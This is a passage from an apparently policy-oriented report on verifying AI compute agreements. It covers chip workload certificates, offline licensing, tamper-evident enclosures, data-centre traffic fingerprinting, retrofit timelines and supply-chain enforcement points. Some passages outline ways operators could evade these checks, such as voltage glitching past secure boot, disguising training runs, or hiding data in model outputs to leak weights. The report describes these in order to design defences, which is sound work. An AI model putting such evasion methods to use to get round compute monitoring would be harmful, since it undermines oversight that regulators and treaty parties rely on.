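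*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes encrypted links between accelerators that would let a verifier confirm which chips are working together. The links could also limit how many chips can connect. This would suit an agreement that caps cluster size, because the verifier wouldn't need to see any code or data.

Chips could sign records of what they did, which Baker and colleagues call workload certificates, so that inspectors could check the work directly. One certificate might state that a particular model came from particular code and data, and another that a particular model produced a given piece of text. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. Making the records complete is much harder, because a developer could show inspectors only the certificates for permitted work. Baker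 and colleagues would use secure boot to run firmware that records everything and that the owner must not be able to turn off unnoticed. Even then, software would have to recognise a model's weights and training data when somebody had deliberately disguised them, and researchers haven't solved that problem.

Inspectors may be able to test a model without seeing it. Confidential computing, a set of security features on recent chips, is designed to let two parties give encrypted information to a program that both have examined in advance. An inspector could supply a secret safety test and a developer a secret model, and the program would release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Everyone involved wanted the project to work, so the pilot is better evidence that the method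 is practical than that it can resist cheating.

### Offline licensing

All these checks produce information that someone still has to act on. Offline licensing instead makes the chip stop working unless it has a current permit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that manufacturers might be able to add to some existing chips through a firmware update.

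A regulator issues a permit, a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the steps in which a processor works. Before accepting the permit, the chip checks that the signature is valid, that the file names the right device and that the serial number is higher than any it has used. The chip then works normally while a meter counts down the allowed cycles. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another permit. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second.

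Under offline licensing, a smuggled chip soon runs out of permits and stops working, even if officials never find it, whereas under a location check it can fail to respond and keep working. The method also suits data centres cut off from outside networks, because the chip's owner can request permits by email or through a website and load them by hand. But the meter counts cycles whatever the chip is doing, so the regulator would need other evidence to decide whether the owner should get another permit. Baker and colleagues suggest issuing a chip's next permit only after its workload certificates have shown compliance.

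Petrie estimates that engineers could build a basic version in three months and a sturdier one in six, though he notes that chip makers haven't published enough detail for a precise estimate. He expects purpose-built hardware to take two to four years. A timetable should treat these figures as one researcher's estimates.

The method also limits how quickly a regulator could act. To stop owners reusing permits, the chip must record each one in memory that nobody can reset, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. With 100 bits and a five-year working life, each permit would have to last about 18 days on average. A regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous training run might therefore have to wait more than two weeks for the current permits to expire, and longer if the owner had saved some. In Petrie's basic design, the chip also loses the rest of its permit whenever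 it loses power, so every restart would use up another bit. Petrie suggests an alternative in which the chip asks for a new permit each time it starts, which avoids the memory problem but makes the system more complicated.

### What inspectors can rely on

How secure a chip needs to be depends on who might attack it. IAPS distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies that won't risk getting caught, companies that will spend heavily on cheating if they can keep it secret, and governments that don't mind being discovered. Fairly ordinary security may be enough for an American cloud company that has a lot to lose. Under a treaty between rival powers, the attacker could be a government with its own laboratories and intelligence services, which can keep the chip for as long as it likes.

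Baker and colleagues judge that the security features in current and next-generation chips are unlikely to be robust against that kind of opponent. They expect that it will still be possible to circumvent on-chip verification until there has been substantial research and investment. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

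The record of similar products supports this judgement. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high-level certification. Hardware specialists told Baker and colleagues in interviews that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are reluctant to give up performance for security. The interviews predate the mid-2025 paper, so practice may have improved since.

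Existing documents leave room for disagreement even about a single feature, such as rollback protection on Nvidia's H100 chip. Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware that lacks a new check, and offline licensing would be easy to evade without it. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's product description that the H100 has it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that it appears to exist but says the present version is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary. Nvidia's description can establish that the feature exists, but only independent testing could show how well it works.

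iPhones give some reason for optimism. In the early 2010s, owners could routinely break their security, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. Apple could keep improving its designs because people replace their phones often, and AI companies replace chips fairly quickly too. But manufacturers can't repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

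Petrie argues that attacks requiring expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip would be difficult to repeat thousands of times. That would make built-in checks useful against smugglers even if a good laboratory could defeat them on individual chips. A flaw in the firmware is more dangerous because the same attack might work on every chip running that firmware. If owners can avoid installing a corrected version, they can keep exploiting the flaw indefinitely.

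How far a chip can be trusted also depends on where it is. Baker and colleagues require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can disable it without leaving signs, and they would inspect randomly chosen chips for those signs. Cameras can also show whether anyone opens a server. The same chip might therefore be trustworthy enough in a declared data centre that inspectors visit but quite untrustworthy in a building they have never seen. That is a problem for offline licensing, which is attractive mainly because it should work on chips nobody can find. Baker and colleagues don't rule out that today's features are already secure enough, but they would add other checks, including external monitors, so that no agreement depends on the chips alone.

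### What owners have to trust

Chip owners face the reverse problem. They can't see inside a processor with billions of transistors, and the firmware that responds to an inspector's queries could also leak information or shut the chip down on a signal from abroad. Critics of location checks compare them with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that was meant to give the authorities access to private communications. The government abandoned it after strong opposition.

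Comparing a simple timing check to the Clipper Chip is unfair. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Clipper Chip was built to let officials read messages, which software that only answers pings can't do. Owners could also examine such software. Nvidia plans to publish the source code of its location tool so that outside researchers can study it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Published code helps only if owners can confirm that their chips run that code and nothing else, and it doesn't cover the rest of the firmware or the silicon underneath. Secure boot adds to the difficulty, because a manufacturer that signs a harmless update could later sign a harmful one under pressure from its government.

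Designers can limit what a check reveals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device that would measure its distance from landmarks without necessarily identifying itself to them. It could report only that it was in a permitted area. This would protect owners who worry about a foreign government holding a map of their data centres. But inspectors would have to trust the device even more, because they would see its conclusion and not the measurements behind it.

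Offline licensing depends on a shutdown function, so no design can promise owners that it doesn't exist, and the question is who controls it. Petrie would keep the decision away from chip makers and could require several regulators to sign each permit, for example two-thirds of an approved group. No signing rule works well with only two governments. If the United States and China must both sign, either can stop the other's data centres by refusing, but if one signature is enough, each can license its own secret clusters. A larger group avoids both problems only if its members are independent of both countries.

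Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a country issues permits to its own chips from a small set of machines that foreign inspectors can monitor. The inspectors could see how many permits the country was issuing but couldn't refuse any. A hidden cluster would need permits too, so inspectors would see more permits than the declared chips could account for. The country would still worry about sabotage of the issuing machines and would want to keep spares in a safe place. This version lacks automatic enforcement, but a government is much more likely to accept it than foreign control of its computers.

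None of these arrangements removes the basic problem that one side usually makes the chip. The Chinese government already distrusts American chips, and if a Chinese data centre used Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to worry that the reports were false. Both sides could agree on a small, open design for the security component, watch its manufacture, and then scan random samples to confirm that the finished chips match the design. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still need to find a reliable way to make that comparison.

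## Can equipment already in use be retrofitted, and how long would it take?

Owners can retrofit many of the accelerators already in use, but the quickest methods are also the easiest for a government to defeat. Software and firmware updates could reach existing chips within about a year. Monitoring devices and protective casings that might withstand a determined state would probably take two to four years, and the main designs published in 2026 are still simulations or plans. The number of chips in use is growing so fast that today's chips will be a small share of the total by then, though still millions.

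### Software and firmware

The fastest retrofit is software that produces workload certificates, which are signed records of what a chip has done. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes versions that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing. The software runs on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators, and an auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

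Nobody has to touch the hardware, so cooling and repairs stay the same. The operator has to cooperate, and the chip maker must already have built in the signing keys. But an operator can run other software that keeps no record. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to falsify them. They don't expect the records to be enough against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access.

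Firmware changes are harder to avoid because secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so every update also needs the manufacturer's cooperation. Few manufacturers would have to be involved, though, since Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Network cards and other components have their own firmware, so their makers could make some of the changes instead.

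The best-known estimate of lead time is Petrie's from 2024, which gives three to six months to write the firmware for offline licensing. Petrie thought the firmware could reach both new and existing chips within a year, reasoning partly by comparison with the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its products in 2021. A licence meter is probably simpler than those restrictions because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

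Writing the firmware may be easier than getting owners to install it. A government can order companies in its own country to update. For owners elsewhere, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the chip's warranty, or of easy approval for future purchases. Each owner would also set the chip's rollback protection to block the old firmware, and the chip would sign a report confirming the change. These incentives should work on a cloud company that buys new chips every quarter, but not on a secret government programme using smuggled chips, which have no warranty.

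An attacker who has the chip can also bypass secure boot. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method of disturbing the chip's voltage at the instant it checks a signature, so that it accepts unauthorised code. Many chips have defences against this.

### Devices outside the chip

Baker and colleagues argue that external devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, because some of them would work even on chips that inspectors don't trust. These devices also require less cooperation from chip makers. They depend mainly on the cooperation of data-centre operators, and five companies own most of the installed base.

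A power meter on a server's supply cable is the simplest such device, and it hardly affects cooling or repairs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how inspectors could use one. An inspector reviews the code of an approved job and records its pattern of power use while it runs. After that, the inspector watches only the meter and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could be ready in less than two years. Without the recorded pattern for comparison, an operator might disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model by running the training perhaps 20% slower, a delay most governments could accept.

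Baker and colleagues would also use meters to check the computing jobs that operators declare. Power readings give an estimate of how much computing the chips did, and the declared jobs should add up to that total. A separate cluster that both sides trust would re-run samples of the jobs to check that they were genuine. The totals are imprecise, however. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra computing for something else.

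Slower network links, meant to restrict a site to running finished models, could be in place sooner. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors can check the cables and switches without reading any code. The limits might block permitted services that handle images or video, and they would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. They also work better with a high training cap than a low one, because at the speeds assumed in the Scher draft, a single group of 128 H100s would reach that draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about three months without any outside links.

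#### A tap on the whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the connections between a data centre and the outside world instead of fitting a device to every server. All traffic would pass through a gateway, which would overwrite the parts of each message's header that could carry a hidden signal. It would also release messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing couldn't carry one either. The gateway would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the inspectors.

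The operator keeps the contents. Inspectors can later choose any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the job and checks that the result is the same. Even if the operator had misreported only one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time, however much traffic there was.

The operator and the inspectors don't have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Glass splitters on the optical cables give each side its own copy of the signal, so the operator can check that inspectors receive only hashes, and inspectors can check that nobody has altered them. This removes one of the slowest steps in other designs, which is getting rival governments to agree that a chip contains no hidden flaws. The accelerators, their cooling and their repair arrangements stay the same.

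Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Equipping the world's data centres would take much longer. So far they have only simulated the device, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that rewrites headers at full speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem, but nobody has yet tested the complete design against a skilled attacker.

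The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it can't stop the work itself. The main problem is that results could be hidden in the text that AI models produce. A model's output can vary slightly when the same job is re-run, so inspectors have to accept small differences. An operator could use those differences to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. This looks practical, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for it, but operators would have to adopt it and keep detailed records of how they ran each job.

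#### Replacement network cards

A monitor closer to the accelerator can detect more. Petrie and Aarne propose a "guarantee processor", which is separate from the accelerator, can be audited, and checks whether the accelerator's use follows agreed rules. It could go in a spare server slot or replace the server's management module, but they prefer the network card, which handles traffic between the accelerators and the rest of the cluster.

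A network card with a guarantee processor could inspect the data passing through it, read the accelerator's memory and encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can use it. Encrypting all the traffic through the card would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's. Amazon fits its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so replacing the card is possible. It could still be expensive for large cloud companies, which have built their network management and encryption around the cards they use now.

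The disadvantage is that chips in the same server or rack communicate mostly over faster direct links that bypass the card. On an H100, those links carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. The card could look for hidden work by reading the accelerators' memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to falsify the readings. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode also blocked such access when they wrote, so Nvidia might have to change that mode.

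### Secure enclosures

An owner could defeat many of these devices by opening the server and rewiring it. A secure enclosure is a casing that reveals such tampering or disables the chips when someone opens it. The kind that only reveals tampering is easier to build and works where inspectors visit regularly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineers could have this kind ready for existing data centres in one to three years. They base this on two to ten person-years of work to adapt seals, locks and cameras, some of which are used in nuclear inspections.

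Tamper protection that disables the chips is harder to retrofit. It could use a bank of capacitors that sends a destructive surge through the accelerator when a sensor detects a breach. It would need a battery to keep the sensors running if the power were cut, and a false alarm would ruin working chips. In April 2025 only four devices on the market, all from IBM or a firm called Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for tamper protection. Petrie and Aarne found no public record of anyone breaking these four, but they expect a state probably could.

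#### Cooling and repairs

Engineers designed existing security enclosures for small encryption processors, but a single Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An air-cooled server needs openings in its casing. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. In a liquid-cooled rack, the pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

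Repairs may be the bigger obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a sealed eight-chip server would have a failure about every 260 days and a sealed 72-chip rack about once a month. The 20,000-chip site in the earlier timetable would have about ten failures a day. Some failures probably need only a restart, so not all of them would require opening a casing.

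Larger enclosures are easier to design, because they don't have to fit a particular chip, but someone has to open them more often for repairs. Operators could avoid some of this by sealing in spare chips and leaving broken ones in place. This works best in racks where every chip connects to central switches. It works less well for Google's TPUs, which connect to their neighbours in a grid, because one dead chip can disrupt the routes between the others. Alternatively, operators could open an enclosure only when an inspector is present, which is feasible at a large site with resident inspectors but not at hundreds of small ones.

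The cheapest detailed design, also one of the largest, is a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, with maintenance doors, angled ducts for air and cables, and filters on the power lines. MIRI, which also published the Scher draft, proposes it in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The enclosure is meant to force all data through the network taps. It doesn't have to be perfect, because at a leak of 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

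MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which are worth about $32 million. That is 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value, or roughly $60 to $260 for each of the 576 accelerators. Guards and inspections would cost far more, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden parts could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment. The research behind the design took three weeks, and MIRI expects governments would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

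Engineers are also working on better sensors, such as an anti-tamper radio, which fills the casing with radio waves and raises an alarm if the pattern of reflections changes. The radio can fit into an existing computer, but the waves have to reach every part of the interior. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build a copy of the enclosure to learn how the radio responds to an attack. Physical defences are harder to prove secure than software, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes, so governments may have to design these defences jointly. TamperSec, a company that makes casings for AI hardware, was recruiting engineers to design and prototype them, according to a notice jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong.

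### New chips with guarantee processors

Chip makers could instead build the guarantee processor into the accelerator. This would make it much harder to tamper with the signals between the two, and nobody could divert chips from the factory before the processor was fitted. Cooling and repairs would change little. However, a deeply integrated processor is harder for outsiders to audit, and each chip maker would have to add it to its own designs.

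The rules could also be changed after installation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the guarantee processor could stop the accelerator unless the owner installs an update about every three months. A phased standard could use these updates to introduce later requirements without further hardware changes.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the processor to all leading designs would take one to four years from the time manufacturers start serious work. They call this estimate rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules, though some sources suggest that a major design change takes about three years. They then add the time that older chips remain useful for frontier development after a new generation appears, which is 2.7 to 3.9 years based on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the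 process would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

The second part of that sum holds only if developers keep building ever larger clusters of newer chips, because that is why old chips stop being useful for frontier development. Under an agreement that caps training at a fixed size, the amount of computing needed to break the rule stays the same, while better algorithms make each old chip more useful to a violator every year. Waiting for old chips to become irrelevant is therefore a reasonable plan for a standard that lets AI development continue, but a poor one for a treaty that tries to halt it.

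### How far to trust the lead times

| Measure | Estimated time | Source | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing firmware | 3 to 6 months to write, up to 1 year to deploy | Petrie | Basic and sturdier versions |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart | Existing network equipment and inspections |
| Power readings with a recorded baseline | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart | Method for recognising approved jobs |
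| Casing that reveals tampering | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne | Adapting existing seals, locks and cameras |
| Added processor with secure enclosure | 2 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart | 1 to 2 years to develop, 1 year to produce and fit |
| Complete system with automated checks | 2 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne | Firmware or added parts, if they fit existing hardware easily |
| Guarantee mechanisms, added or built in | 2 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart | Development of either kind |
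| New chips displacing old ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne | Design, then displacement at the frontier |

None of these figures comes from a completed project. They are also not fully independent, because Petrie wrote or co-wrote the sources for four of them, and Scher and Thiergart rely partly on earlier work by Petrie and colleagues for their view of added processors. So agreement among the figures is weak evidence that they are right.

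The time estimates count from when the work is funded. Petrie and Aarne propose a project costing $10 million to $100 million, in which designing the guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years. They hoped to have systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, but the results from 2026 don't suggest the field is on that schedule. Cankaya and colleagues have a simulation, MIRI has a parts list, and Tee and Happel's fingerprinting experiment covered 24 chips. These projects make the designs more credible but don't test how long it would take to make and fit a million devices.

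Developing automated checks could also delay the complete system, because a device that records everything is of little use without software to identify which work is allowed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the work on recording and checking would take roughly 40 person-years. Until that software exists, human inspectors would have to read the logs, and owners would have to reveal more to them.

### How quickly old chips lose their share

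Suppose every new chip complies with the standard from a certain date, and nobody retires an old one. If total capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, old chips make up 1/*g*ᵗ of capacity after *t* years.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 18 November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. That is slower than in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that capacity tripled. Epoch AI finds some evidence in quarterly sales that growth is slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

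The table also includes three other rates. Growth of 3.3 times a year is Epoch AI's earlier figure for average growth since 2022. Growth of 2.3 times a year matches an Epoch AI estimate, used by Petrie and Aarne, that Nvidia's installed capacity doubles every ten months. The lowest rate is an assumption, included to show what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

| Yearly growth | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Part of third-year production needed to replace all old capacity |
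|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% | 89% |
| 2.3 times | 43% | 19% | 8% | 4% | 15% |
| 2.6 times | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 9% |
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

At the current rate of growth, a rule for new chips alone would cover 85% of capacity within two years. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth can continue past 2030, because data centres would start to use a significant share of the world's electricity. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips installed before the rule would still provide almost a third of capacity after three years.

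Old chips make up a shrinking share of capacity because the total grows, but they still exist. If the rule for new chips began on 1 January 2028, the old stock would be about 120 million H100-equivalents, made up of the 20 million that existed at the end of 2025 and about 100 million from the earlier sales projection. If the average chip were as fast as Google's seventh-generation TPU, that would be about 50 million chips. Three years later they would make up 6% of capacity, but 1% of them, linked together, could perform 10²⁷ operations in about ten days, which would reach the highest training limit in any of the proposals compared earlier.

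Retirement removes old chips slowly, because the stock grows so fast that most of it is always young. Chips can also stay with the same user for several years under long cloud contracts, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes of OpenAI. If each chip works for exactly five years and capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, about 62% of the capacity in use on 1 January 2028 would be less than a year old, and only 15% would be more than two years old. Only that 15% would have retired by January 2031, leaving 85% still working. The 62% installed during 2027 would retire during 2032.

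### When to retrofit, replace, move or switch off

Whether a retrofit is worthwhile depends mostly on how much longer the chip will be used. Suppose that chips are used for five years, and that work on an added processor and enclosure starts in January 2027 and takes two to three years, including fitting. A chip sold in December 2027 would then have about three or four years of use left, and retrofitting it would make sense. One sold in mid-2025 would have between six and eighteen months. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept a cost increase of about 5% to satisfy regulations, or $1,500 on a $30,000 chip. If the chip loses value evenly, that would be a quarter of the $6,000 it is worth at the start of its last year.

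Equipment that serves a whole site is a safer investment, because it stays useful when the chips change. A gateway on the data centre's outside connections can also monitor the next generation of accelerators, while an enclosure made for one server model is scrapped with the server. Owners replace models quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips largely displaced the H100 and H200 in sales in 2025. It would therefore be sensible for large sites to start with firmware, cameras and network taps, and to add enclosures only for newer chips.

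At the current growth rate, replacing all the old capacity would take about 63% of a year's chip production if done in the first year after the cut-off, but only 9% if done in the third. Requiring replacement before the third year would cause a severe shortage, and it might not be possible, since compliant designs could take up to four years.

The owner of a small cluster, such as three eight-chip servers, can't justify a network gateway or a resident inspector. Moving the servers to a monitored site would usually be simpler than retrofitting them in place. Liquid-cooled racks are harder to move because the new site needs the right pipes and power supply.

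That leaves chips that nobody can monitor, such as those with insecure firmware at sites that inspectors can't enter. Switching them off is technically easy, and Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the site's power use. The shutdown would be disruptive if the same building also ran hospital records or a payment system. An unplugged chip can be plugged back in, so the owner would have to hand it over, destroy it or keep it in sealed storage.

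#### How deadlines fail

If the deadline arrives before approved equipment is available, governments will have to choose between shutting down working data centres and granting exemptions. They would almost certainly grant exemptions, much as shipping states gave shipowners two more years to fit ballast-water systems. A server shut down for a day to fit a device loses about 0.05% of a five-year working life, but one left idle for a year waiting for the device loses 20%. Governments might also approve a weak device to meet the deadline. If the old stock consists mostly of eight-chip servers, more than six million of them would need the device, and a serious flaw in it could mean doing much of the work twice.

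A deadline five years away fails for the opposite reason, because most of the old chips would go out of service before it arrived. Few owners would have to retrofit their chips, and they could all use them unmonitored until then. Delaying the rule for new chips would do the most harm. At current growth, a one-year delay would increase the stock of old chips from about 120 million H100-equivalents to more than 300 million. It would also give anyone planning to evade the standard another year to stockpile legal chips without safeguards, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists among the main ways around such a system.

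A rule for new chips can't require built-in guarantee processors before anyone makes them, but it could require hardware that is easy to retrofit. From 2028, for example, every new server might need a replaceable network card, a free slot for a guarantee processor, and firmware that owners can't roll back. Technicians could then fit the monitoring equipment when it was ready, without waiting for a new generation of chips. Manufacturers already sell servers with some of these features.

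For older equipment, a deadline for fitting a monitoring device, say twelve months after inspectors approve one, would work better with a backup deadline. Owners would have to retire any chip without a device five years after its manufacture, whether or not inspectors had approved one. Most of the old stock would come under monitoring by 2030 if engineers finished the device early. Even if they failed completely, the last unmonitored chips would go out of service by the end of 2032, with replacements spread over several years because the limit depends on each chip's age. Some owners would lose chips they could have used for longer, but by then those chips would be a tiny part of the world's capacity unless growth had slowed sharply.

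## At which points in the supply chain can a standard be enforced?

A deadline for new chips works only if someone can refuse chips that don't meet the standard by then. Governments can arrange this most easily at a chokepoint, a stage of making, moving or running equipment that few firms or places control. An AI chip passes through several chokepoints before it is finished. After that it can change hands many times, and governments can't firmly control it again until someone installs it in a large data centre.

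### From lithography machine to finished chip

Chip making begins with lithography, in which a machine prints circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Either ASML or the Dutch government can stop a factory from getting one, and Chinese chip makers have had to work without them. But ASML doesn't choose what its customers print, so controlling its machines is a better way to enforce rules about which countries may have advanced factories than rules about what a chip contains. Other factory equipment comes from more suppliers, and some has reached China illegally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announces a settlement with one American supplier over such exports.

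The machines print the logic dies that do a chip's calculating, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run, according to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. TSMC knows who placed each order and how many wafers it made. AI chips are only a small part of advanced chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment.

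The die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply almost all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares at 50%, 33% and 18% respectively. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, and the same four American designers bought nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects a shortage of HBM to last through 2027. While the shortage lasts, a memory maker can turn away a buyer whose chips fail a standard and still sell everything it makes.

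Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one device. TSMC dominates this stage too, and the four designers take 80% to 85% of its capacity. Packaging is probably the best place to check individual chips, because accelerators can be recognised at this stage by their large memory stacks, and few customers are involved.

This stage is also a good place to check companies' records against each other. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so 100,000 finished chips need 800,000 stacks. If the memory makers report delivering 880,000, an inspector would have to account for the other 80,000, enough for another 10,000 chips. Some would be in storage or broken, but the inspector would know how many to ask about.

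A standard could add a test between packaging and sale. A recent Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule on licences for selling certain AI chips to China already requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chips' performance first. The same laboratory could check whether a chip has a working identity key.

Most of these factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, but the United States claims authority over many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) describes one use of this power against a German company that shipped about $72 million of foreign-made components to Huawei. An international standard would be more durable if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands adopted it in their own law, since a foundry would then have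 to follow it even if the United States stopped enforcing it.

### Why control weakens after assembly

Finished chips go into servers, which companies such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE build. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, while others buy through a chain that starts with a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply a large network of smaller resellers around the world. Each seller may know its own customer but nothing about the buyer after that.

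Legal responsibility also weakens as chips move down the supply chain. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips, but they must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is still bound by American export law, but arresting its owner requires extradition, and tracing its sales may be impractical without help from its government.

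Resale matters much more for rules about where a chip is than for rules about what it contains. If a laboratory has approved a chip's design and the factory has built it correctly, the chip still has its safeguards after five resales. Regulators therefore don't need to watch every reseller to keep new non-compliant chips off the market. They do need to know about resales if a rule restricts where a chip may be, or if owners of old chips must retrofit them.

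Enforcement becomes easier again at installation, because five American companies own most of the installed chips. An operator can check each chip's serial number and refuse to install any that don't meet the standard. The electricity supplier can also cut power to chips of any age. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort for a monitored site if other checks fail. But the supplier can measure only how much electricity a building uses, and a steady 10-megawatt load could come from 10,000 H100s or a cryptocurrency mine. A power cut also won't stop a site that has its own generators.

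The last point of enforcement is firmware updates and repairs, which a manufacturer can refuse to an owner who hasn't complied. Unlike enforcement at chip factories, this can apply to equipment sold years ago, provided the owner still wants the manufacturer's support.

The table lists these stages in order. For fabrication, it also gives Counterpoint Research's figure for TSMC's share of all contract chip making, including older and simpler chips.

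| Stage | Who could refuse, with market share | What they can observe | Jurisdiction | Chips reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Which factory has each machine | Netherlands; US export rules | New |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of advanced logic; 75% of contract chip making (third quarter of 2026) | Customer, process and number of wafers | Taiwan; US export rules | New |
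| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026) | Buyer and number of stacks | South Korea and US | New |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, dominant for leading AI chips | The finished chip and its memory | Taiwan; US export rules | New |
| Server assembly | Several large builders | Chip serial numbers and first buyer | Builder's country; US export rules | New |
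| Distribution | A few distributors, then many resellers | Usually only the next buyer | Each seller's country; US export rules | New and second-hand |
| Installation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% of capacity (end of 2025) | Serial numbers, location and some information on use | Host country; US for American owners | New and existing |
| Power supply | Local utilities | Total load of the site | Host country | New and existing |
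| Firmware and repairs | Nvidia, over 60% of capacity; Google and Amazon much of the rest | Chips sent for repair or connected for updates | Mainly US | Existing, if the owner wants support |

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

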